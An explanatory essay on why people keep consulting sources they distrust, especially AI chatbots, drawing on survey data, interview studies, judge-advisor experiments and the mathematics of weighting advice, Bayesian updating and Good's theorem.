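# How people reason about sources they call unreliable but keep consulting

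## What does it mean to rely on a source you do not trust?

People often consult sources they call unreliable. They ask a chatbot for a date they mean to check, read a newspaper whose politics they dislike, or ask a salesperson what a repair ought to cost. In *Do We Know What They Know We Know?*, Pal, Duddu and colleagues (2026) interviewed eight graduate students in computer science. One said, "I know AI hallucinates [invents facts] and makes mistakes." But because asking a chatbot is private and nobody judges the question, the student said, "I use it way more than I probably should."

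Whether the student is being unreasonable depends on what "use" means. Psychologists who study advice, engineers who study how operators handle automatic systems, and philosophers who study belief have all worked on parts of the problem, but they sometimes mean different things by the same word.

### Trust and reliance

The standard distinction between trust and reliance comes from *Trust in automation* (Lee and See, 2004), a review of research on how people use autopilots, plant controllers and similar machinery. It defines trust as an attitude, the expectation that a person or machine will help you reach your goals when the outcome is uncertain and you could be harmed if it does not. Reliance is the behaviour of letting what a source says shape your judgment or action.

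Earlier writers had defined trust as an expectation, a willingness to be vulnerable, or the state of being at risk. Lee and See organised these definitions using a sequence from social psychology, in which beliefs shape attitudes, attitudes shape intentions, and intentions lead to behaviour if circumstances allow. Factors such as workload and self-confidence also affect behaviour, so a researcher who defined trust as behaviour could not tell an operator who switched on the autopilot because they trusted it from one who had too much else to do.

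Trust and reliance can each occur without the other. Lee and See describe operators who trust an automatic system and intend to use it but run out of time to engage it. The philosopher Duncan Pritchard (2026), in *Generative AI is untrustworthy*, gives an example of the reverse. A client knows that a tax adviser is slapdash but that the adviser's boss regularly audits the work, so the client has good reason to rely on the adviser but no reason to trust him. Pritchard also uses the philosopher Jennifer Lackey's example of a creationist who teaches evolution well because her job requires it. He argues that her pupils should rely on her lessons, although she believes none of them and he would not call her trustworthy.

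In both of Pritchard's cases something other than the speaker's character stands behind the answer: an audit, or a body of experts who agree with the lesson. The student with the chatbot is in a different position. Privacy is a reason to ask a chatbot, but it has no bearing on whether the answer is right. (Pritchard's own usage differs slightly from Lee and See's. He treats reliance as an ingredient of trust, so that nobody could trust without relying. Lee and See's usage is the more convenient one for the present question, because it lets the attitude and the behaviour vary independently.)

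Trust and reliance do seem to vary largely independently. Patton and Wickens (2024), in *The relationship of trust and dependence*, reviewed studies that measured both trust in automation and dependence on it, and found that the average correlation between them was quite low. Pyae (2026), in *Verification Without Distrust*, asked 153 frequent chatbot users whether they generally trust a chatbot's answers and whether they double-check before acting on them. The correlation was .01, on a scale where 0 means no linear relationship and −1 would mean that more trust always went with less checking. The survey used a single question for each concept, relied on self-reports, and drew mostly on young students in technical subjects. It can rule out a moderate or strong link, but not a weak one. Checking is also an imperfect measure of low reliance, since a person may check an answer and then use it.

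Experiments cited in *Beyond "AI Can Make Mistakes"* (2026) found that a task's complexity and uncertainty changed how much people relied on an AI system without changing how much they trusted it.

### Consulting, being moved, adopting, believing

"Relying on a source" can still cover several acts. Suppose someone guesses that two cities are 600 km apart and then asks a source, which gives 2,100 km. They have *consulted* the source. If they raise their guess to 800 km, the source has *moved* them. If they write down 2,100 km, they have *adopted* its answer. If they think the cities really are 2,100 km apart, they *believe* it. Reliance in the sense defined above begins when the answer moves the person, so consulting alone does not count.

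People sometimes consult a source without relying on it. *Do Students Rely on AI?* (2025) analysed 315 conversations that college students had with ChatGPT during short quizzes, at a time when few of them knew the tool well. Overall, the students relied little on its answers. The study doesn't show how students behave now that chatbots are familiar, but it does show that frequency of use is a poor measure of a chatbot's influence on people.

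People can also adopt a claim without believing it. The entry on belief in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy distinguishes believing a claim from accepting it, where accepting means ceasing to inquire and acting as though the matter were settled. A scientist may accept a theory as a basis for research without thinking it literally true. Conversely, a person about to climb a ladder may believe it is stable but still test it before acting on that belief, because they could fall if they are wrong. Belief also comes in degrees, which philosophers often represent as numbers from 0 (certainly false) to 1 (certainly true). Someone can therefore put the chance that a chatbot's answer is right at 0.6, build a first draft around it, and refuse to print the answer unchecked.

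The student's remark does not show which of these the student is doing. A person who uses a chatbot "way more" than they should might be collecting ideas to test or copying answers they half doubt. Only the copying is in some tension with their stated doubt.

### Four ways of being unreliable

An "unreliable" source can be noisy, biased, or both. *Receiving Other People's Advice* (Yaniv, 2004) models a numerical estimate as the sum of the truth, a constant bias, and random error, or noise. Noise scatters estimates in both directions, as when a friend guesses the dates of historical events and is sometimes too early and sometimes too late. Bias shifts them in one direction, as when a navigation app always understates a journey by ten minutes. Averaging many noisy estimates brings you closer to the truth, but it doesn't remove a bias they share. If you know the size of a constant bias, you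 can easily correct for it, for example by adding ten minutes to the app's estimate.

A source may also be unreliable because it gains from your being wrong. This can look like bias, but it depends on what the source wants from this particular listener, and the source may do harm by leaving things out. Pritchard gives the example of a car salesman who realises that a customer is badly mistaken about a car's condition and does not correct them. Everything he says may be true, so checking his statements would not reveal the problem. The customer would do better to ask what he has left out.

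Finally, a source may be good on some questions and bad on others. Chatbot users seem to think of their tool mostly in this way. In the accounts Pyae collected, people tied their doubts to particular kinds of failure, and mathematical errors were among those they mentioned most. A postgraduate quoted in *What Shapes User Trust in ChatGPT?* (2025) had trusted ChatGPT for gathering information until he looked up its references and found that they did not exist. He then stopped trusting it for "more complex situations" rather than giving up on it. Lee and See use the term functional specificity for trust that varies with how well a system performs each function, as opposed to a single level of trust in the whole system. A general verdict such as "chatbots make things up" is nearly useless for a source of this kind, because the user needs to know whether the source is bad on the question at hand.

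A source can have all four faults at once, and a person who says "I don't trust it" rarely says which they mean.

### Directional trust

A person might also reasonably expect a source to show only whether a guess is too high or too low. Suppose the true distance is 900 km. The 2,100 km answer is then wrong by 1,200 km, four times the error of the original 600 km guess, but it correctly indicates that the guess was too low.

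*Directional trust* (a descriptive label, not an established technical term) means expecting a source to point the right way without expecting its details to be right. A student might trust a chatbot this way, expecting it to name the right topic to read about but not to supply a real reference.

The closest established idea is directional accuracy, from forecasting. Steve Cook, writing on how to teach forecasting to economics students, points out that a forecast can correctly predict whether a market will rise or fall and still have a larger error than one that gets the direction wrong. He cites Leitch and Tanner (1991), who found that profits from economic forecasts tracked directional accuracy more closely than they did conventional measures of error. According to Bürgi (2025), in *Assessing the accuracy of directional forecasts*, directional forecasts are also used in meteorology and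 medicine, and statisticians have formal tests for them.

A market forecast points up or down from today's price, which is the same for everybody, but advice points up or down from the listener's own estimate. The same answer that helps someone who guessed 600 km would push someone who guessed 1,200 km the wrong way. Whether a source points in the right direction therefore depends on the listener as well as the source, and a person with no idea of the answer cannot use directional trust at all. Even when the direction is known, how far to move depends on how large the source's errors tend to be.

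### Measuring how far a source moves someone

Psychologists use the *judge-advisor experiment* to measure how far people move toward someone else's estimate. A person (the judge) makes an estimate, sees another person's, and may then revise. In Yaniv's version, 30 students answered 15 questions about the dates of historical events. They then saw each question again with their own answer and an estimate that a computer drew at random from earlier participants' answers. They received a small bonus for each final estimate that was more accurate than average. They did not learn the correct dates during the experiment.

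His sample question asks when the Suez Canal first opened. The judge's first answer is 1905 and the advisor's is 1830. Researchers then compute the *weight of advice*:

weight of advice = (final estimate − first estimate) ÷ (advice − first estimate)

If the judge settles on 1890, the weight is (1890 − 1905) ÷ (1830 − 1905), or −15 ÷ −75, which is 0.2. The judge has moved a fifth of the way. A weight of 0 means that the judge ignored the advice, 0.5 that they split the difference, and 1 that they adopted it. (The canal opened in 1869, so this advisor, too, was right about the direction and wrong about the size.)

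The measure falls outside the range from 0 to 1 when a judge moves away from the advice or overshoots it, though *Advice taking when the stakes are high* (Løhre and Halkjelsvik, 2024) puts such cases at perhaps under 5%. When the advice matches the first estimate, the formula divides by zero, so it misses cases where advice only makes a person surer of their estimate. Weights also tend to cluster at 0, 0.5 and 1, because many people choose between the two estimates instead of blending them (Løhre and Halkjelsvik, 2024). Averages can hide this clustering, since the average weight is 0.4 both when ten people each move 40% of the way to the advice and when six of them ignore it and four adopt it.

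The weight of advice measures only how far a judge moves an estimate toward the advisor's. It does not show whether the judge trusted the advisor, believed the final number, or was wise to move.

### Calibration and appropriate reliance

To say whether moving was wise, researchers need some standard of success, and two are in common use.

*Calibration* is a match between stated confidence and accuracy. For example, a calibrated person is right about 70% of the answers they give with 70% confidence. People are often poorly calibrated. In *Being Rational and Being Wrong*, Dorst reports that 200 test-takers who judged which of two American cities had the larger population were 75% confident on average and right 45% of the time. The idea applies equally to a chatbot that gives a confidence level with its answers. Lee and See use the word differently, for a match between a person's trust and a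 system's real abilities. Even calibrated confidence may not be useful. A chatbot that attached 70% to every answer and was right 70% of the time would be perfectly calibrated, but its confidence levels would not help users spot the wrong answers.

*Appropriate reliance* means following a source when it is right and not following it when it is wrong. Following it when it is wrong is *overreliance*, as when the crew of the cruise ship *Royal Majesty* let a faulty navigation system take them off course for 24 hours until the ship ran aground. Rejecting it when it is right is *underreliance*. Raees and Papangelis (2026), in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, reviewed 22 experiments on AI advice and found that researchers do not agree on how to score this. Ten of the studies looked only at whether people ended up following correct advice and rejecting incorrect advice. The trouble is that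 a person who already had the right answer, and then saw an AI system agree, scores as relying appropriately even if they paid no attention to it. Another ten used a stricter method that Schemmer and colleagues introduced in 2023, which counts only the cases where the advice and the person's first answer differ in correctness:

| First answer | Advice | Final answer | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong | Right | Right | Appropriate: the person accepted help |
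| Wrong | Right | Wrong | Underreliance |
| Right | Wrong | Right | Appropriate: the person held firm |
| Right | Wrong | Wrong | Overreliance |

Both methods assume that advice is either right or wrong, and that people either follow it or do not. That suits a diagnosis or a multiple-choice question, but it fits the 2,100 km answer poorly. Because that answer is wrong, any reliance on it is overreliance on a strict reading, even though a person who moves a fifth of the way toward it, from 600 km to 900 km, reaches the correct answer.

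## Who consults sources they call unreliable, and why?

Many people, like the graduate student, doubt chatbots but use them anyway. Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports on interviews with 1,397 American adults in March 2026. Of these, 76% thought they could trust information from AI only some of the time or hardly ever, and 27% said they had never used an AI tool. Even if every non-user was a doubter, at least 49% of adults had used AI and gave it one of the two lowest ratings, which is about two-thirds of everyone who had used it.

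Other polls find fewer doubting users. The survey organisation NORC asked 1,090 adults in November 2025 how much they trust the information AI provides. NORC's *AI Adoption Report* (2026) found that 20% of people who used AI daily in their personal lives had not much trust or none at all, as did 26% of weekly users and 47% of occasional users. Weighting these figures by the size of each group puts doubting users at about a third of all users, or one in five adults.

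The gap between two-thirds and one-third probably comes from the polls' wording. Someone who thinks AI is right often enough to be worth asking but wrong often enough to need watching would probably tell Quinnipiac "some of the time" and count as a doubter, but tell NORC "some trust" and count as a truster. Many people who consult a source they call unreliable probably fall in this middle group, and no poll can give a single correct count of them. Ipsos' *People don’t trust AI tools, but use them anyway* reports that two in three AI users say they do not trust the tools but use them regardless, which is close to Quinnipiac's figure.

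Doubt keeps some people from using chatbots. *Americans and AI 2026* (Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues, 2026), based on a Pew Research Center survey of 5,119 American adults in February 2026, reports that 49% of adults use chatbots, about a quarter use them daily, and about four in ten use them to search for information. Pew asked the other 51% why they never do. Among these non-users, 45% named distrust of the chatbots' accuracy as a major reason and another 30% as a minor one (Pew Research Center, *Why don't people use chatbots?*, 2026). Lack of interest (60%) and worries about personal data (54%) were more common as major reasons. Distrust of accuracy is therefore a major reason for not using chatbots for about 23% of all adults, less than a third of the share who expressed doubt to Quinnipiac.

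AI use has also grown despite people's doubts. Between April 2025 and March 2026, the share of Americans who told Quinnipiac pollsters they had used AI to research something they were curious about rose from 37% to 51%, while trust hardly changed. The polling centre AP-NORC reports that daily chatbot use rose from 6% in 2024 to 11% in 2026, though AP-NORC's question gives lower figures than Pew's. In AP-NORC's *State of the Facts 2026*, 9% of adults were extremely or very confident that information from AI is reliable, and 49% were not very or not at all confident.

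### Who the doubting users are

People who use AI are still more likely to trust it. In NORC's poll, 80% of daily users had at least some trust in AI's information, compared with 20% of people who never used it. Reuters Institute's *Emerging uses of AI chatbots for news* (2026), which draws on surveys in dozens of countries, shows a similar gap, with 44% of chatbot users and 17% of non-users trusting news from chatbots. People may come to trust a tool by using it, or those who trust it may use it more, and a single survey cannot distinguish between these explanations. Pyae found almost no relationship between trusting a chatbot and checking its answers, so trust seems more closely related to whether people use a chatbot than to whether they check what it tells them.

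As a result, most people who use AI with little or no trust in it are occasional users, about six in ten in NORC's figures. Adults aged 30 to 44 were the least trusting age group, with 42% reporting some or a lot of trust, yet 65% of them used AI in their personal lives, almost the same share as among people aged 45 to 59. In Quinnipiac's poll, college graduates were more likely than other adults to say they could trust AI "some of the time" (58% against 44%) and less likely to say "hardly ever" (19% against 32%).

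Programmers are an extreme case, because they use AI heavily and know a good deal about it. Stack Overflow's *Developers remain willing but reluctant to use AI* (2025) summarises the question-and-answer site's survey of more than 49,000 developers. ADTmag's *Stack Overflow Survey* (2026) reports that 84% used AI tools in their work or planned to, up from 76% a year earlier, but 46% distrusted the tools' accuracy and only 33% trusted it. Programmers can run the code an AI tool gives them, but this is a limited check, since a common complaint was of output that runs and still wastes their time.

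In *When Should I Trust This?* (2026), a survey of chatbot users, 81% said they had come across inaccurate answers in the previous 30 days, though most of them said this happened only sometimes or rarely. Pew Research Center found in 2025 that about half of the people who get news from chatbots at least sometimes see news there that they think is inaccurate, and that 24% find it easy to tell what is true.

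### Older cases: Wikipedia and the news

Before chatbots, people also consulted sources they called unreliable. Head and Eisenberg (2010), in *How today's college students use Wikipedia for course-related research*, held focus groups and ran a survey at six American colleges. Most of the students often used Wikipedia for background, though they turned to course readings and Google more often. Head and Eisenberg attributed its appeal to its coverage, its convenience, and how current and easy to understand it was. They did not think students expected it to be very credible.

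Watching distrusted news is harder to explain, because viewers could simply stop. In *Why do people watch news they do not trust?*, Tsfati and Cappella (2005) examined a personality trait called need for cognition, roughly how much someone enjoys thinking things through. People who distrusted the news generally watched less of it, but the link was weaker among those high in need for cognition, presumably because even a dubious report gives them something to think about.

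According to the Reuters Institute, trust and use are less closely linked for news on social media than for news from chatbots, probably because people often come across news on social media while doing something else, without deciding to consult it. People choose to ask a chatbot, so their use of one they distrust needs more explanation.

### The reasons people give

Two interview studies asked people who get news from AI to explain why. Nick Hagar, of Northwestern University's Generative AI in the Newsroom initiative, described the first in the *Columbia Journalism Review* article *AI Versus Accuracy?* (2026). All 20 participants preferred to ask AI rather than go directly to a news publisher, and they knew the answers were imperfect. Barchas-Lichtenstein, Mishra and colleagues (2026) conducted the second, *Action, Ease & Personalization*, for the Center for News, Technology & Innovation.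 They interviewed 53 people in the US and India who followed the news and used chatbots at least weekly.

These people differ somewhat from the doubters in opinion polls. Most of CNTI's interviewees had a generally favourable view of chatbots and a generally unfavourable one of the news media, apart from their own preferred outlets. Well over half remembered getting an inaccurate answer, but few could describe one, and nobody saw it as a reason to stop using chatbots. "Imperfect" describes their view of chatbots better than "unreliable". Both samples are small and include only people who already use the tools, so they leave out anyone whose doubts made them give up.

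Two kinds of reasons come up in the interviews and larger surveys. A chatbot can be easier to ask than the alternatives because it is fast, private or the best option available. People also need less accuracy when they want a general sense of a topic or have little at stake.

Speed is the most familiar reason. Hagar's participants thought a quick, condensed answer was worth the loss of accuracy for most of what they were doing. One of CNTI's interviewees in India had a chatbot plan a five-day trip to Dubai in under 20 seconds, and estimated that doing it by hand would take four to five hours. In the Reuters Institute's survey, 39% of people who use chatbots for news said they do so because it is faster. But checking uses up the time saved, so people who use a chatbot purely for speed have a reason not to check it. Only 20% of AP-NORC's respondents thought it easy to verify information from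 AI.

Getting oriented in an unfamiliar subject is a better reason, and a common one. One of CNTI's American interviewees called chatbots "an 80/20 source", meaning that they supply 80% of the information for 20% of the effort, but added that you have to be careful about relying on the 80%. Others asked chatbots who a public figure was, or how another country's legal system worked, because news stories often don't explain such things. The Reuters Institute found that the most common reason for using chatbots for news, given by 42%, was wanting more depth or explanation. Among AP-NORC's respondents, 46% expected AI to make complicated information easier to understand, but only 22% expected it to make it easier to know what information about the government is true. This distinction is close to what the previous section called directional trust.

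People who use a chatbot to orient themselves in an unfamiliar subject are badly placed to notice its mistakes. One of CNTI's interviewees had recently received the previous year's college football schedule from a chatbot, and another noticed that all the articles a chatbot linked to were out of date. Both caught the problem because they already knew the subject. A lawyer among the interviewees had likewise caught a chatbot inventing facts about case law, and now checks legal answers against books and Google. People new to a subject lack the knowledge to catch such errors, and their impression of how often a chatbot errs comes largely from the subjects they know.

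The student in the previous section gave privacy as the reason, and the fuller results of that study show why privacy can outweigh trust. Pal and colleagues had eight graduate students compare explanations of electrical engineering written by people and by AI. Some explanations were wrong, and sometimes the labels were swapped. The students trusted teachers and teaching assistants more because they had taught the material before and knew where students get stuck. But the students still avoided asking them for fear of looking incompetent or being a nuisance ("I don't want to bother them," one said).

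With only eight participants, the study can show that a motive exists but not how common it is. If two of the eight gave a certain reason, the 95% confidence interval for the true share would run from about 3% to 65%, even if they were a random sample of computer science graduate students. They were not, because they volunteered through class forums and referrals. The study also recorded which explanations they preferred and what they said about their habits, but did not observe how often they asked a chatbot or a teacher.

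In early 2026, the research organisation KFF polled American adults and found that 32% had asked a chatbot about health in the past year (*1 in 3 Adults Are Turning to AI Chatbots for Health Information*, 2026). According to further results from the poll in Texas 2036's *AI is reshaping how some Americans get health information*, 36% of these users said they did so because they felt more comfortable looking things up privately, and 41% because they wanted information before deciding whether to see a doctor or other provider.

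Some people in the same poll used AI because they lacked a better option. About one in five of those who used AI for health said the cost of care or difficulty getting it was a major reason. According to PBS, roughly two in ten users said they had no time to make an appointment, had felt dismissed by a provider or were too embarrassed to talk to a person. One of the graduate students said, "If I am stuck at 2 AM, AI is my only option." In such cases it makes little sense to compare the chatbot with an expert, because the alternative is getting no answer.

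News consumers face a milder version of this, since they have alternatives but distrust them more. One CNTI interviewee in India avoided television news because of its bias, and ranked written reports from the scene first, chatbots second and YouTube last. Several others thought chatbots were fairer than any single outlet because they draw on many, but CNTI's researchers point out that chatbots learn largely from the same media these people were trying to avoid.

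Consulting an unreliable source is easiest to defend when little depends on the answer. One American interviewee told CNTI that they rely fully on chatbots only for things they do not care much about. Others used a chatbot to understand the requirements for a visa or a legal agreement, then confirmed them on an official website. Hagar's participants also returned to established outlets for deeper research and important stories.

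But people also consult sources they doubt on serious matters such as money and health. Two of CNTI's Indian interviewees asked chatbots to forecast Bitcoin prices or market swings and traded on the forecasts immediately. A third interviewee had lost money by following a chatbot's financial advice and was now very sceptical of its stock predictions, but still asked for them. A Gallup poll that PBS reported found that only about a third of people who had recently used AI for health information trusted its accuracy.

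### What people say and what they do

Nearly all of these figures depend on people describing their own habits accurately. According to CNTI's *About This Study*, self-reports of how people get information are unreliable, so the researchers asked interviewees to share their screens and talk through what they were doing.

The difference is clearest in whether people open the sources behind an answer. Reuters Institute's *Generative AI and news report 2025* (2025) found that many people said they treat AI answers as a first pass and check them elsewhere, especially on health and politics. In the institute's 2026 survey, 9% of respondents used chatbots for news, and a little under half of those users (4% of all respondents) said they always or often click through to the original news source. When CNTI's researchers watched people, few clicked, and most judged the answer by how reputable the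 listed sites were. One interviewee said "you can always double check if you want to", and took this to mean there was no need. Some of Hagar's participants similarly thought that if they could trust CNN, they could trust an AI answer that cited it.

In *Signals, Evidence, and Context*, Biswas and Lin (2026) studied what users type after reading a chatbot's answer. They collected 489,283 answers, each with the user's next message, from two sets of real conversations, one that users had shared publicly and one from users who had agreed to take part. A language model sorted the messages into those that checked the answer ("What is your source?" or "Are you sure?"), those that challenged it by disputing or correcting it, and those that accepted it by simply carrying on. In 368,644 cases, the user was replying to a claim or recommendation that could be checked. Users checked or challenged 28.7%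 of these and carried on after the rest.

This does not prove that people exaggerate how much they check. Biswas and Lin could not see web searches, phone calls, or questions put to a second chatbot, which was the most common way of checking among CNTI's interviewees. They also had to leave out every answer that got no reply, so the data omit both people who left to look an answer up and people who simply believed it. But 28.7% may overstate how much real checking took place within the chats, because "Are you sure?" only sends the question back to the source that gave the answer. The language model's sorting was also imperfect. A human reviewer agreed with it on 89% of a sample of messages it had labelled as checking and 92% of those it had labelled as challenging, but nobody measured how many it missed.

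Conversations also varied widely around the average. In the most sceptical tenth of the 18,847 conversations with at least five checkable exchanges, users questioned about 70% or more of the answers. Such conversations were more common when the user wanted technical help (14.0%) or information (12.4%) than when they wanted help with writing (5.2%). A user who had just questioned one answer was 25.5 percentage points more likely to question the next, but most of this difference arose because some conversations were sceptical throughout, not because one bad answer set off a run of questions.

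Users often had little to check within the chat. Almost a third of the answers (31.9%) appealed to research, experts or some other authority, but 1.33% contained a web address. When an answer expressed uncertainty, checking became only about 10% more likely relative to carrying on. Biswas and Lin did not measure what users believed. Someone who carried on may have trusted the answer, used it while doubting it, or looked it up somewhere else, and researchers cannot tell which from the logs.

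## When does an unreliable source deserve any weight?

A chatbot user who half doubts an answer but uses it anyway may be acting sensibly, depending on how much the answer should change their view. For simple questions, that amount can be calculated exactly. Almost any source deserves some weight if its mistakes are independent of the user's, though a poor source deserves little.

### The best weight for a poor source

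Suppose you and a friend each guess the distance between two cities. Neither of you tends to guess high or low, and your mistakes have nothing to do with your friend's. Your guesses typically miss by 100 km and your friend's by 200 km, as measured by the standard deviation. Squaring these gives the *variance*, or average squared error, which is 10,000 km² for you and 40,000 km² for your friend.

If you put a weight *w* on your friend's guess and the rest on your own, the average squared error of the blend is

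(1 − w)² × your variance + w² × friend's variance

This is smallest when

w = your variance ÷ (your variance + friend's variance)

Bednarik and Schultze (2015), in *The effectiveness of imperfect weighting in advice taking*, derive the same formula in a different way, by finding the true distance that would make the two guesses most probable.

Your friend therefore deserves a weight of 10,000 ÷ 50,000, or 20%. Giving them that much cuts your typical error from 100 km to about 89 km, or 11%. A friend as good as you would deserve 50% and cut your error by 29%. One whose errors were ten times yours would still deserve about 1%, but the benefit would be too small to bother with.

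You rarely know these variances, so it matters what happens if you get the weight wrong. The average squared error is a parabola in *w* with its lowest point at the best weight, so any weight between zero and twice the best weight is better than ignoring the source. In the example, that means any weight between zero and 40%. Giving the friend's guess a weight of 10% still reduces the error to 92 km, but 50% raises it to 112 km, and adopting the guess outright doubles your original error. If you give a source too little weight, you lose at most the improvement it could have given you, but too much weight can make your estimate worse than ignoring the source.

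Bednarik and Schultze's equations show that averaging your guess with another person's makes it less accurate once their variance is more than three times yours, which means a typical error about 1.7 times as large. They also found that weighting the guesses worked better than picking whichever seemed better, except when one person was far more accurate and the judge knew who it was but badly underestimated the gap.

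Their model leaves out bias, but it is easy to add. If your friend's guesses also lean 200 km in one direction, and you don't know about it, the square of the bias joins the denominator:

w = your variance ÷ (your variance + friend's variance + bias²)

The friend now deserves a weight of 10,000 ÷ 90,000, or 11%. If you know the size and direction of the lean, you can subtract it and return to a weight of 20%.

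*Context of advice*, a thesis chapter on why people discount other people's opinions, describes several similar faults that even a competent adviser can have. A colleague may discourage you from applying for a promotion because she wants it herself. She may have thought about your holiday for a minute when you have thought about it for weeks, or she may sound surer than she is because she always sounds sure. Each of these adds error, so it is reasonable to start by giving someone else's opinion somewhat less weight than its apparent quality suggests. Experiments on the weights people actually give can test whether they discount too much.

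### Shared mistakes

Errors that you and the source have in common do more damage than noise or bias of the same size. Let *C* be the covariance of the two sets of errors, which is their correlation multiplied by both typical errors. The best weight becomes

w = (your variance − C) ÷ (your variance + friend's variance − 2C)

With a correlation of 0.5, C is 0.5 × 100 × 200, or 10,000. That equals your own variance, so your friend's guess, which deserved 20% of the weight before, now deserves none. Their guess is in effect your guess with extra noise added, as if you had both read the same faulty article and they remembered it less well. At higher correlations the weight becomes negative, which means you should move away from your friend's guess, though hardly anyone knows a correlation well enough to act on that.

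Herzog and Hertwig (2009), in *The Wisdom of Many in One Mind*, measured how much independence matters. They asked 101 students at the University of Basel to date 40 historical events, and the students were typically off by about 130 years. Some students later guessed again, and averaging their two guesses reduced their errors by only 0.3 percentage points, because the second guess drew on the same knowledge as the first. Averaging a student's guess with another student's reduced errors by 7.1 points. When students had to assume that their first guess was wrong and think of reasons why before guessing again, averaging their two guesses reduced errors by 4.1 points.

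The same reasoning applies to people who check one chatbot by asking another, as many of CNTI's interviewees did. If the two chatbots were trained on the same material and make the same mistakes, their agreement is much weaker evidence than agreement between two equally accurate, independent sources.

### Moving in the right direction

A person who knows too little about a source to calculate a weight may still have directional trust in it. In the earlier example, the true distance was 900 km, the person guessed 600 km, and the source gave 2,100 km. How far should the person move from their guess toward the source's figure?

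If the source lies on the same side of your guess as the truth, your new error is the difference between your original error and the distance you move toward the source. Moving therefore helps as long as you move less than twice your original error. Here your guess is off by 300 km, so any move under 600 km helps. The source is 1,500 km from your guess, so that means giving it any weight below 40%. Splitting the difference gives 1,350 km, which is off by 450 km and worse than your original guess.

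Herzog and Hertwig work out when splitting the difference with a source helps, and call this the gain range. A source on the opposite side of the truth from you helps if it is less than three times as far from the truth as you are. In the example that limit is 1,800 km, so a source that is off by 2,100 km falls outside it. If you move only a fifth of the way toward the source, it can be up to nine times as far from the truth as you are and still help. A source on your own side of the truth helps only if it is closer to the truth than you are. Otherwise, any step toward it makes your estimate worse.

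People who need advice don't know how far off their own estimate is. But if they move it by a distance *s* that is small compared with their likely error, it ends up closer to the truth by *s* when the direction is right and further away by *s* when the direction is wrong. If the source points the right way with probability *q*, the average gain is (2*q* − 1) × *s*, so a small step is justified whenever *q* is above 0.5. For example, with a source that is right about direction 60% of the time, a step of 50 km gains 10 km on average.

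Ordinary advice is not much better than a coin flip at showing which way to revise an estimate. Larrick and Soll (2006), in *Intuitions About Combining Opinions*, use the term *bracketing* for two estimates that fall on opposite sides of the truth. In Herzog and Hertwig's study, the guesses of two different students bracketed the true date in 17.6% of cases, so each guess pointed the other student in the right direction. In the other 82.4%, both guesses erred on the same side, and only the less accurate student was pointed the right way. Ignoring ties, a randomly chosen fellow student's guess therefore pointed in the right direction about 59% of the time.

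Larrick and Soll showed that if two people's estimates ever fall on opposite sides of the truth, averaging their estimates will be more accurate than the two people typically are. They also found that many people mistakenly think an average can be no more accurate than the typical person whose estimates went into it.

The result is easy to over-apply to a source you have reason to think is worse than you. In the city example, the guesses of 600 km and 2,100 km fall on either side of the truth and miss by 300 km and 1,200 km, or 750 km on average. The midpoint misses by only 450 km, so averaging beats picking one of the two at random. But a person who had a good idea which guess was likely better would have kept their own, which missed by 300 km. Averaging is the right policy when you cannot rank the source against yourself, but if you think it is worse, it is better to move less than halfway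 toward its guess.

### Yes-or-no questions

Many questions have no answer partway between yours and the source's, but the source can still change how confident you should be. Suppose you are 80% sure that a bill has passed, and a friend who is right about such things 70% of the time tells you it has not. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a probability on new evidence, is easiest to apply to odds, and 80% is odds of 4 to 1. Your friend would disagree with you 30% of the time if you were right and 70% of the time if you were wrong, so you multiply the odds by 3/7. They fall to 12 to 7, or about 63%.

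You should be less sure, then, and keep your answer. The same calculation for friends of different quality gives:

| How often the friend is right | Your confidence if they disagree | Your confidence if they agree |
|---|---|---|
| 30% | 90% | 63% |
| 50% | 80% | 80% |
| 70% | 63% | 90% |
| 80% | 50% | 94% |
| 90% | 31% | 97% |

On a yes-or-no question, one friend's disagreement can change your answer only if the friend's accuracy is higher than your confidence. If you are 80% sure, two friends who are each right 70% of the time and who independently disagree with you lower your confidence to 42%, which is enough to change your mind.

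On yes-or-no questions, a friend who is right half the time is worthless as a source. *Context of advice* points out that a random number is likewise worthless as an estimate, because it doesn't depend on the truth. But a friend who is right only 30% of the time is exactly as informative as one who is right 70% of the time, since you can reverse their answers.

That trick works only if the question has two possible answers and you know the source is bad. On a multiple-choice question with four options, a source that is right 30% of the time is slightly better than chance, so its answer counts weakly in favour of the option it names. If you think a new acquaintance is equally likely to be the 70% kind or the 30% kind, their disagreement should not change your confidence in your answer, but it should make you suspect (62% to 38%) that they are the 30% kind.

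How a source comes by its accuracy also matters. In a parliament where 70% of bills fail, someone who predicts that every bill will fail is right 70% of the time, but their prediction about a particular bill gives you no information beyond the failure rate.

If you only have to give an answer, the friend in the first example has made no difference. But people often have more options than yes and no. A journalist who prints a fact from memory when at least 75% sure of it, and otherwise looks it up, would now look it up. A weak source can be useful for showing which answers need a better one, if checking is easy enough.

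### Is it always worth asking?

According to a classic result, consulting a weak source does no harm, provided that asking is free, even if the source often makes no difference to what you do. Torsell (2024), in *Janina Hosiasson and the Value of Evidence*, traces the history of this result, which is usually named after the statistician I. J. Good, who published a three-page proof in 1967. Frank Ramsey had proved something similar in a note he never published, and the Polish logician Janina Hosiasson published a closely related argument in 1931.

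According to Good's theorem, a rational person never lowers their expected utility by learning something for free before they choose. (Expected utility is the average value of the possible outcomes, weighted by how likely the person thinks each one is.) Ahmed and Salow illustrate this in *Don't Look Now* with a bet on a racehorse and a free tip. They stress that "the forecast needn't be reliable in your opinion"; you only need some opinion about how reliable it is.

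Suppose you can bet $1 at even money on a horse that you give a 40% chance of winning. Without a tip, you don't bet and gain nothing. Now a tipster who is right 70% of the time offers a free forecast. There is a 46% chance that he will pick your horse, and if he does, its chance of winning rises to 61% and the bet is worth 22 cents on average. If he doesn't, you still don't bet. The tip is therefore worth about 10 cents to you before you hear it. If you had given the horse an 80% chance, you would have bet regardless of his forecast, and the tip would have been worth nothing.

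The proof generalises this. Write *e* for each thing you might learn, P(e) for its probability, and EU(a | e) for the expected utility of an act *a* once you have learned it. Someone who chooses without looking must pick a single act for all cases. Someone who looks first can pick the best act for each case:

Σ P(e) × max EU(a | e) ≥ max Σ P(e) × EU(a | e)

The expected value of looking before deciding can't be lower than that of deciding without looking, because a person who looks can still do what they would have done anyway. Torsell notes that it is strictly higher unless the same acts would be best whatever the person learned.

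The theorem justifies consulting a source you distrust, but only in expectation, so a particular tip may still mislead you. It also depends on conditions that everyday consultation can easily break.

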